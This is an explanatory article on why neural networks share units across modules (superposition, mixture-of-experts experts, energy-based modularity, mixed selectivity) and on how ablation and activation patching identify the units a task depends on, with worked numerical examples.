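# Units shared across modules in modular neural networks and how interpretability methods find them

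## What does it mean for a unit to be shared between modules?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many simple steps. These steps depend on millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are right. Training often makes parts of the network specialise, so that some matter mostly for arithmetic, say, and others for grammar. Engineers can also design this specialisation in from the start. The specialised parts are called modules, and they rarely stay fully separate. A component that several modules depend on is a shared unit.

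Sharing matters because nobody can remove, edit or explain a shared unit for one module alone. Deleting a neuron to make a model forget one skill also harms every other skill that depends on that neuron.

### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

The smallest part that researchers usually study is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as its input.

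Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

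$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, the stream at any depth is a plain sum: the token's starting values plus everything that earlier components wrote. This is what makes it possible to single out one component, take its contribution away and see what changes.

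An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the others, mixes information from them in those proportions, and writes the mixture to the stream. A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It expands the token's stream into a much longer list of numbers, applies the nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the list back to the original size.

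Each entry of that longer list is a neuron in the usual sense. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that the word can also refer to a single dimension of any activation. A decent reason to prefer the MLP's entries is that the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes the individual entries meaningful units of the computation, whereas no operation in the residual stream favours one axis over another.

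A unit is any part of a network that a researcher can single out and switch off, such as a neuron, an attention head, or something larger. The same two tasks can share most of their units or almost none, depending on the size of the units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits of different tasks, where a circuit is the set of units that matter most for a task. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. With one selection method, in Google's Gemma-2 models, any two tasks' circuits scored between 0.62 and 1.00 when the units were whole components. When the units were neurons, no pair in any model scored above 0.19, except for two closely related tasks that scored 0.35 to 0.56.

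### What counts as a module

A structural module is defined by the connections between neurons. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the outside. This definition uses only the weights, so it doesn't describe what any group does. Using a graph-clustering algorithm, they found that trained networks usually divide into such groups more cleanly than networks with random initial weights.

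A functional module is a group of units that serve one task or one kind of input, wherever they are in the network. The best evidence for a module is a double dissociation, a test neuroscientists developed on patients with brain damage, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a different region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply this standard to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. A similar pattern appears in large language models. In the six models tested in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling a tiny set of neurons from a task's own domain, such as language or physics, cut accuracy by 18 to 26 percent, compared with 2 to 4 percent for matched neurons from other domains.

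A network whose wiring looks clearly modular can have almost no functional specialisation, at least in a toy network. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman studied a network small enough to control completely. It had two halves of 100 neurons each, and each half received its own handwritten digit. The task was to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. Béna and Goodman then varied the number of connections between the halves. On two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained. The third measure rose earlier, when roughly one in nine remained. Wiring and function may differ because distinct functions often have to share information, which, as *Clustering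 units in neural networks* (2022) points out, would make strict separation between structural modules counterproductive.

Engineers build a designed module as a separate network from the start. This guarantees that the modules have separate weights, but not that they do separate work. In the experiments in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, a learned gate chose between modules, and standard training did not reliably divide the task in a way that a person could make sense of.

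### The mixture-of-experts layer

The most important designed modules today are the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. An MoE layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This saves compute, since a model can have far more weights than it uses on any one token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes layers with up to thousands of experts, with only a handful running for each example.

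For a token with residual-stream vector x, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i, $g_i(x)$ is the gate (the weight the router gives that expert), and S is the set of selected experts.

A layer with four experts might run only the two with the highest scores. The router multiplies the input x by its own weights to get a score for each expert, say 1.10, 2.30, 0 and 1.79. The softmax then turns these scores into proportions. It raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 3, 10, 1 and 6, and divides each result by their total, 20, to get 0.15, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.30. Experts 2 and 4 have the largest proportions, so only they run. If expert 2 outputs (2, 0) and expert 4 outputs (0, 4), the layer writes 0.50 × (2, 0) + 0.30 × (0, 4) = (1.0, 1.2) to the residual stream.

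*RouterInterp* (2026) uses that version, in which the gates of the selected experts need not add up to 1. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the router takes the softmax over the selected experts only. The gates become 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and the output is (1.25, 1.5). Both versions select the same experts.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) describes Mixtral 8x7B as having eight experts in each of its 32 layers and using two per token, a routing sparsity of 25 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, or about 6 percent.

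An expert in a mixture-of-experts model is a unit, because a researcher can switch it off, and also a module with units of its own. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) counts the neurons inside each expert as in an ordinary MLP, which gives 14,336 per expert in Mixtral. No neuron belongs to two experts, since each expert has its own weights. But the router may send tokens about law and tokens about chemistry to the same expert, and a neuron inside that expert may be used for both, so both experts and neurons can be shared.

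### One concept per neuron, or many

Sharing also depends on how a network stores concepts, a question that neuroscientists asked about brains first. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, distinguish codes by the fraction of neurons that are active at once. In a local code each concept has a neuron of its own. In a distributed code each concept is a pattern over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. A distributed code is sparse if only a few neurons are active for any concept and dense if about half are. With eight neurons, numbered from left to right and either on (1) or off (0), four concepts might look like this:

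| Concept | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 |
| blue | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| Paris | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 |
| tax | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Patterns available | 8 | 28 | 70 |

The last row counts the patterns with exactly one, two or four neurons on. The local code can represent only eight concepts. The other two can represent more, but their concepts can interfere with one another. If dog and blue are present together in the sparse code, neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and a further concept stored on neurons 2 and 3 would also seem to be present. Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rates interference as absent in local codes, controlled in sparse ones and strong in dense ones. For generalisation the ranking reverses,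 and local codes do worst. Under a local code, nothing a network learns about one item carries over to another, because the two have no neuron in common.

Each column shows which concepts one neuron responds to. Neuron 1 in the local code responds only to dogs, which makes it monosemantic. In the sparse code it responds to dogs and to blue, two concepts with no obvious connection, which makes it polysemantic. Barez and colleagues report that polysemantic neurons are common in trained networks. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap, though they stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

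### Reuse, superposition and general machinery

A unit is shared if two or more modules depend on it. Only an intervention can show this dependence, because a neuron can fire during a task without contributing to the answer. The standard intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace the unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, then measure how much worse the network does on each task.

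Even ablation doesn't show what the unit was doing for each task. Suppose two tasks each depend on 100 neurons and share 30 of them. The overlap is 30 percent of either set, or a Jaccard index of 30/170, about 0.18. We can't tell from either number why the 30 neurons are in both sets, and there are at least three quite different possible reasons.

One is reuse, in which the unit does the same computation for each module. The clearest example comes from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, that the company's researchers published in 2025 in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They found a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that pushes towards an answer ending in 5. It is active for 36 + 59. It is also active in a list of academic citations, at the point where the model has to predict the year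 of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*: the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the predicted year changed. When they put in the feature for 9 + 9 instead, the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998, which is what a genuine adding step should do. (The unit here is a learned feature and not a single neuron, but the logic is the same for both.)

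Superposition is nearly the opposite kind of sharing, in which a unit takes part in unrelated computations. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a running state over time, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task required a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required a judgement of which of two stimuli was stronger. These tasks have no computational step in common. Yet in networks with a smooth, S-shaped activation function, ablating the neurons assigned to one task damaged the other so much that the score for double dissociation was 0.00, compared with 0.59 in networks with a different activation function. When the researchers instead ablated directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, the score rose to 0.37 with a rotation of the axes and to 0.47 with a more flexible linear map. This suggests that the two tasks used the same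 neurons but were at least partly separable.

This experiment does not show superposition in the full sense, because nobody measured whether the network represented more features than it had neurons. Saha and colleagues treat superposition and functional separability as different questions. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. For the question of sharing, it matters that the two tasks used the same neurons for different computations.

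The remaining possibility is that the unit is general-purpose, meaning that nearly every input needs it. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports an extreme case in LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that takes both images and text. Masking just five neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than a hundredfold, and the model produced only end-of-sentence markers. Masking the same five neurons had this effect for all ten object categories tested, and the model also collapsed on pure text. InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b, another image-and-text model, collapsed only after at least 1,200 neurons were masked. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, in which masking a handful of neurons reduced scores on every evaluated task to zero. Neurons like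 these will turn up in the overlap between any two tasks, so finding them there is no evidence that the tasks have anything special in common.

Some MoE models include experts intended for general use. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs two fixed experts on every token, plus six that its router picks from 64 others. The two fixed experts are usually called "shared experts", a looser use of "shared" that means only that they always run. Only ablation could show whether the model needs them for every kind of input.

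## Why would training produce shared units instead of separate ones?

Training lowers the network's loss, a number that measures its errors, and the usual loss has no term that rewards or penalizes modules. Units become shared when sharing reduces the errors or leaves them unchanged. Sharing can help when several modules need the same computation, or when the network has fewer units than features to represent. Sharing is less likely when it makes modules interfere with each other, either while the network processes an input or while it learns.

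### What sharing saves and what it costs

If Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate adders for plain sums and for citations, they would take up more units than a shared one, and the citation adder would have to learn addition from citations alone.

Modules with no step in common gain nothing from sharing units, and under the right penalty they can separate completely. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks learned four separate functions of four separate inputs, with an extra penalty modelled on the noise in real neurons, and their connections became fully modular. When the task also required a step that mixed the four streams, the networks confined the mixing to as few layers as possible and kept four separate blocks in the others.

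Even unrelated modules may share units because a network has limited capacity. Text refers to an enormous number of people, places and ideas, most of them very rarely, and a network would soon run out of neurons if it used a separate one for each.

Sharing units also causes interference. Interference in processing happens when two modules use a unit on the same input, so later layers receive a blend. Interference in learning happens when an update meant for one module changes a weight that another depends on. In extreme cases, a network loses an old task when it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) links this to superposition, in which features compete for limited room.

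### Superposition with five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when superposition pays. It receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter hidden list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, b is a learned constant, and each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Each feature in the data is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

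With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stored more features when they were zero more often. When the features were never zero, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

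We can check by hand why the pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. To read a feature back, the network multiplies its direction by the hidden vector. For directions of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle: 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the five readings are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

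The ReLU removes the negative readings. To remove the two readings of 0.31 as well, the network can lengthen every direction to 1.20 and set b to −0.45, which gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, a perfect answer. (Weaker signals suffer a little: a value of 0.5 comes back as 0.28.)

If features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, the readings become 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0. The network misses both and gives a positive reading only for feature 2, which is absent.

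How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is independently present on 5 percent of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 2 percent of inputs. If each is present half the time, that figure rises to 81 percent, which makes the pentagon nearly useless.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, show the same trade-off with two on/off features in one dimension, each present with probability p. Storing one and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. Storing both in opposite directions gives an error only when both are present, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 the expected error is ten times smaller.

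The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the loss has roughly two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum, the interference, rises as their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that in a linear network it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes this because negative overlap costs nothing when only one feature is present. As Shi and colleagues show, no arrangement of five unit-length directions in a plane has less total squared overlap than the pentagon's 7.5. But most of that overlap is negative. Only about 13 percent is positive, and that is all the constant b has to deal with.

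The overlaps also cause interference in learning. Suppose a later neuron reads the hidden layer through its own weights, and training strengthens its response to feature 1 by adding a small multiple η of that feature's direction to those weights. With unit-length directions, the neuron's input from feature 2 rises by 0.31η and its input from feature 3 falls by 0.81η, even if neither feature appeared in any training example. Dedicated directions would have left both inputs unchanged. Overlap also leaves small weights between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and see them as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than just its behaviour on one example.

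Whether features occur together is a fairly good predictor of whether they share dimensions. In the toy models, features that never occur together took opposite directions, while features that always occur together took perpendicular ones whenever there was room. The experiment most relevant to modules used two bundles of ten features in ten hidden dimensions, with the features in each bundle always appearing together. The directions within each bundle were nearly perpendicular, so nearly all the overlap was between bundles. If we treat each bundle as a simple module, the two modules used the same ten dimensions with almost no interference within either one. A trained language model might do the same with, say, chemistry and French poetry.

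### From dimensions to neurons

The hidden layer in that model has no nonlinear function, so no axis is special and the results don't yet concern neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network to compute absolute values. Computing one feature's absolute value takes two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so without sharing, the network's 40 neurons could serve only 20 of the task's 100 features. When features were present on 30 percent of inputs or more, every neuron served a single feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent, all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while others served several less important ones.

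Computing with shared neurons requires many more of them than storing features does. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a result by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons. Representing m on/off features takes only on the order of log m dimensions. For m = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 4,500 neurons compared with 20 dimensions.

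Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", so this may not happen to the same extent in large models. There is some evidence that it does, because the toy model reproduced a pattern known from language models, in which a neuron responds most strongly to one concept and more weakly to several others. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without a shortage, for example through a simple rotation.

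### Sharing when there are enough neurons

If two features each have their own neuron, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers the original code, so Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition. Why would training settle on the rotated version?

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found an answer based on energy. They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input with one weighted sum and reconstructs it with another. The inputs are a set of sources s, such as an animal's position and speed, and the code z must satisfy

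$$z = W_{\text{in}}s + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad s = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z \ge 0$$

The activity can't be negative because real neurons can't fire at a negative rate. Among all codes that reconstruct the sources perfectly, the best code has the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activity plus λ times the squared weights. There are more neurons than sources, so no neuron has to be shared between sources. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

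When a neuron's activation can't be negative, a source that swings between −1 and 1 needs an offset of 1, which uses energy on every input. A neuron that mixes two sources needs an offset large enough for their lowest combined value. That offset is large if both sources reach their minimum together. If they never do, one mixed neuron can need less offset than two separate neurons combined.

Two small sets of inputs $(s_1, s_2)$ show how either separate or shared units can result. The corner set has the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. The diamond set has (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The separate code has unit activities $z_1 = s_1 + b$ and $z_2 = s_2 + b$. The mixed code rotates this code by 45 degrees, giving $z_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2 + b$ and $z_2 = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2 + b$. In each case, b is the smallest offset that keeps the activities from going negative.

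| Inputs | Code | Offset b | Activity of neuron 1 on the four points | Its average square | Energy of both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Separate | 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Corners | Mixed | 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41, 1.41, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Diamond | Separate | 1 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Diamond | Mixed | 0.71 | 1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 | 1 | 2 |

Neuron 2 has the same average square as neuron 1 in every row, so the last column is double the one before it. On the corners, separate neurons have the lower total, 4 against 6 for mixed neurons. Mixed neurons have the lower total on the diamond, where the two sources are never extreme together, with 2 against 3.

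The weight penalty is the same for both codes. The separate code has two input weights of 1, whose squares add up to 2, and the mixed code has four of size 0.71, whose squares also add up to 2. The output weights add another 2 in both codes. Dorrell and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed strength of encoding, the weight penalty is lowest when the sources' directions are perpendicular, as they always are in a modular code. Moving the directions slightly away from perpendicular changes the penalty only to second order, so any reduction in activity determines which code is better, whatever the value of λ.

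Their Theorem 2.1 turns the comparison into an exact test. Shift each source so that its average is zero, and flip its sign if needed so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code is modular if and only if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more sources,

$$\Big(\min_i w^\top s^{[i]}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\ne k} w_j w_k\,\langle s_j s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i s_j^{[i]}\Big)^2$$

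Here i runs over the inputs and the angle brackets denote an average over them. The right-hand side is the penalty for the separate neurons' offsets, and the left-hand side is the penalty for the mixed neuron's offset, adjusted for correlations between the sources. The correlation is zero in both example sets. With equal weights of $1/\sqrt2$, the inequality holds for the corners (2 > 1) but fails for the diamond (0.5 > 1), and one failure is enough to make some mixing optimal.

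Theorem 2.2 states the same condition geometrically. It uses a matrix F with the sources' squared minima on the diagonal and their negated correlations elsewhere. The points y with $y^\top F^{-1} y = 1$ form a curve, usually an ellipse. The best code is modular exactly when this curve fits inside the shape made by stretching a rubber band around the data. In both examples F is the identity matrix, so the curve is a circle of radius 1. The circle fits inside the square formed by the corners but extends outside the diamond.

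### Range, not independence

Earlier theory covered only statistically independent sources, where knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. The theorems don't require independence. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 40 percent of the inputs and the other two corners 10 percent each. The sources are now strongly correlated, yet the separate code still has a loss of 4 and the mixed code a loss of 6. Corollary 2.3 shows more generally that the best code is modular if every combination of extreme values occurs. The range of combinations matters much more than how common each one is.

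The rule can fail in edge cases because it assumes perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners, with one of them appearing only 1 percent of the time. The neurons stayed separate when errors carried a heavy penalty, but with a lighter penalty the network failed to reconstruct the rare corner accurately and mixed the sources.

They then tested the idea in networks that the theorems don't cover. In one task, a small ReLU network with 25 hidden neurons received an image with a single pixel lit and had to output both the region of the image containing the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. With non-negative activity and penalties on activity and weights, separate groups of neurons encoded the two answers. Without these constraints, the neurons mixed them. Removing a single corner combination from the training data didn't break the separation,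 but removing more did. Removing data along the diagonals, or adding correlations that kept all the combinations, disrupted the separation much less, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong. A nonlinear autoencoder and an image model showed the same pattern.

In recurrent networks, the sources can be rhythms. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. When one frequency was twice the other, the waves never reached their low points together, so a corner of their joint range was missing, and the network mixed them in the same neurons. When the ratio was irrational, every combination eventually occurred, and the network used separate neurons. Other fractions, such as 3 to 2, also led to separate neurons, though the proof covers only some of these cases. Nonlinear recurrent networks showed the same three results. The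 researchers also trained a ReLU network to imitate a small random network whose internal states they controlled. The ReLU network stayed modular even when the states were correlated, as long as the data included the extreme combinations of states. It lost its modularity when the researchers removed those combinations.

Another of their experiments shows how separate units can be mistaken for shared ones. A recurrent network tracked three objects, whose positions were sometimes linked, and used separate neurons for each. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to respond to both, because the analysis left out the object they represent.

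### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have long debated neurons that respond to several variables at once, a property they call mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) reported in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. They argue that a nonlinear mixture makes the neurons' activity easier to decode.

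Suppose an animal should respond when exactly one of two signals, A and B, is present. Comparing a weighted sum of an A neuron and a B neuron with a threshold can't do this, because A alone and B alone must each exceed the threshold, but the two together must not. A third neuron that fires only when both signals are present solves the problem, since A + B − 2(A and B) is 1 when exactly one signal is present and 0 otherwise. The first two neurons were already enough to represent both signals, so a neuron that responds to several things may indicate spare capacity just as easily as a shortage of neurons.

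The evidence for this account is uneven. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make representation more reliable and efficient whatever the task, and so should appear widely in the brain. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited mixed coding in two brain areas linked to complex tasks, with more in the prefrontal area than in the parietal.

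Dorrell and colleagues offer energy as another explanation and apply it to two experiments that seemed to conflict. Both involved grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In one experiment, every combination of reward and position could occur, and the cells' code stayed purely spatial. In the other, rewards stayed in fixed places, so some combinations were impossible, and the cells' firing positions shifted towards the rewards. When the researchers trained recurrent networks on a blend of the two situations, the networks used separate neurons for position and reward until every room had fixed rewards.

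### How well the energy argument fits transformers

The three main assumptions of the energy argument hold only loosely in a language model. Activity is non-negative after a ReLU, but many current transformers use other activation functions in their MLPs that allow some negative values, and the residual stream and attention head outputs can be positive or negative.

The energy penalty is a bigger problem. Dorrell and colleagues compare their weight term to weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly during training. But in their theory only the activity term determines whether neurons are separate or mixed, and standard language-model training has no such term. With weight decay alone, the two codes in the worked example would tie, and even that tie depends on the inputs being unmixed. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory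 to sources that arrive already blended together, as they would in the middle of a transformer. In that case the weight penalty can turn a separate code into a mixed one, or the reverse.

The exact test also applies only to sources that are single numbers. For sources with several dimensions, such as a direction on a circle, Dorrell and colleagues prove that a full range of combinations leads to separate neurons, but they have no exact condition for when mixing is better.

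Many features in text are closer to on/off switches that are nearly always off, and the two theories treat these features differently. In the most common input they are all off, so every source is at its minimum, and mixing such features never saves energy. If there are enough neurons, the energy argument therefore gives no reason to share them. Under superposition, sharing causes little interference because rare features are seldom active together, and a shortage of neurons makes it worthwhile. For rare features, then, the number of neurons available matters most. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which have more neurons, and researchers have since been able to check this prediction inside individual experts.

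## How do researchers find the units a task depends on?

To show that two tasks share a unit, researchers first need to know which units each task depends on. They find these units with ablation and related interventions, which replace a unit's activation with another value. The result depends on the value they choose and on how the rest of the network responds. That response can hide a unit that both tasks use.

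### Why strong responses aren't enough

Recording activations is easier than changing them, but experiments on image classifiers suggest that a neuron that fires for one kind of input is not necessarily part of the module for that input. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes work that Morcos and colleagues published the same year. The team measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image over the others, then silenced it and recorded the loss in accuracy. The two measurements were largely unrelated, and neurons with no clear preference were as likely to be important as neurons with a strong one.

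Overall accuracy could hide damage to a single class, so Zhou and colleagues looked at the class that lost the most accuracy after each ablation. That loss correlated only weakly with the neuron's selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for their class, but ablating many others made no difference.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, silenced neurons one at a time in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. Silencing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 percentage points and mostly affected the digit 1. Silencing another lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, with drops of more than 80 points on 1, 4, 7 and 9. If each digit counts as a task, the second neuron is a shared unit. The newly misread digits also lay close together on a map that places similar images near each other,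 so the neuron may detect a visual feature they have in common. The network would then be reusing the neuron across digits, though the ablation alone doesn't prove this.

Readable labels can mislead in language models too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. They listed the components whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In each model, one or two neurons from this list carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. Some of the other components had no effect, and some pushed the model away from the correct answer.

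### Choosing a replacement value

Each kind of replacement value carries an assumption about what the unit would output if it had nothing to contribute.

Zero ablation assumes that zero is a neutral output, which is reasonable for a neuron that is usually off. But if a unit always outputs something near 10, later layers never received a zero from it in training, so the damage from zeroing it may have little to do with what the unit does. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the researchers avoided zeros in their main experiments for this reason, although replacing outputs with zeros or with averages gave similar results.

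Mean ablation replaces a unit's output with its average over many inputs, on the assumption that only variation around the average carries information. If a unit outputs exactly 5 on every input, mean ablation changes nothing, while zero ablation could break the model. A search with mean ablation will therefore miss general-purpose units whose output is steady, while a search with zero ablation may find them for every task. The average can also be a value the unit never outputs, such as 5 for a unit that outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest.

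Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, so the replacement is always a value the unit really takes. The method assumes that the two inputs require different behavior from the unit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these replacements removed the component's direct contribution to the answer, but the effect varied a lot between replacements.

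Ahmad and colleagues show that all three methods are points on a single scale. They pair each statement with a partner of the opposite kind, one true and one false. If m is the midpoint between the unit's two activations, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original, then a replacement value v has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is 1 when the unit keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when it takes the partner's value. Suppose a unit's activation is 11 on the true statement, 9 on the false one and 10.4 on average over the whole dataset. Then the midpoint m is 10 and the difference Δ is −2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0.4, which moves the unit 30 percent of the way from its true value to its false one. Zero ablation gives a dose of −10, which moves it 5.5 times that distance.

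This can distort comparisons between tasks. If the same unit takes the values 1 and −1 in a second task, zero is their midpoint, and zero ablation disturbs the unit eleven times more in the first task than in the second. The unit could then look specific to the first task even if both tasks use it in the same way.

### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching makes the comparison more precise. Researchers write a minimal pair, two prompts that are nearly identical but need different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The procedure has three steps:

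1. Run the model on both prompts and store every unit's activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activation with its value from the alternative prompt.
3. Measure how far the output has moved towards the wrong verb.

The usual measure is the difference between the logits of the two verbs, where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before the softmax. If the difference is 3.0 in favour of "are" and falls to 1.2 after the patch, the unit's effect is −1.8. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a unit n as

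$$I(n) = L\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x')))\big) - L\big(M(x)\big)$$

Here x is the original prompt, x′ the alternative, M the model, L the measure of its output, and "do" marks the overwriting.

Both prompts in a patching experiment require the model to parse English, so a unit that parses them identically has the same activation in both, and the patch leaves it unchanged. The results therefore omit many general-purpose units, and a unit's absence from them doesn't show that it is unimportant.

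The choice of alternative prompt partly defines the task. In indirect object identification, a standard test, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the alternative prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. The method of altering the prompt also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that when groups of neighbouring MLP layers were patched in GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, adding random noise made a few layers stand out much more sharply than swapping tokens did. Two tasks can therefore appear to use different units only because researchers altered their prompts differently.

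A large patching effect doesn't show that a unit stores the relevant skill. The unit may only pass on or amplify a signal from earlier layers, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching*. To look for the source, they copied the weights of single units from a model trained further to follow instructions into the version without that training, keeping the input fixed. The units whose weights restored the instruction-following state were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal. A routing head like this could appear in the results for many tasks even if each skill is stored elsewhere.

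### Estimating every unit at once

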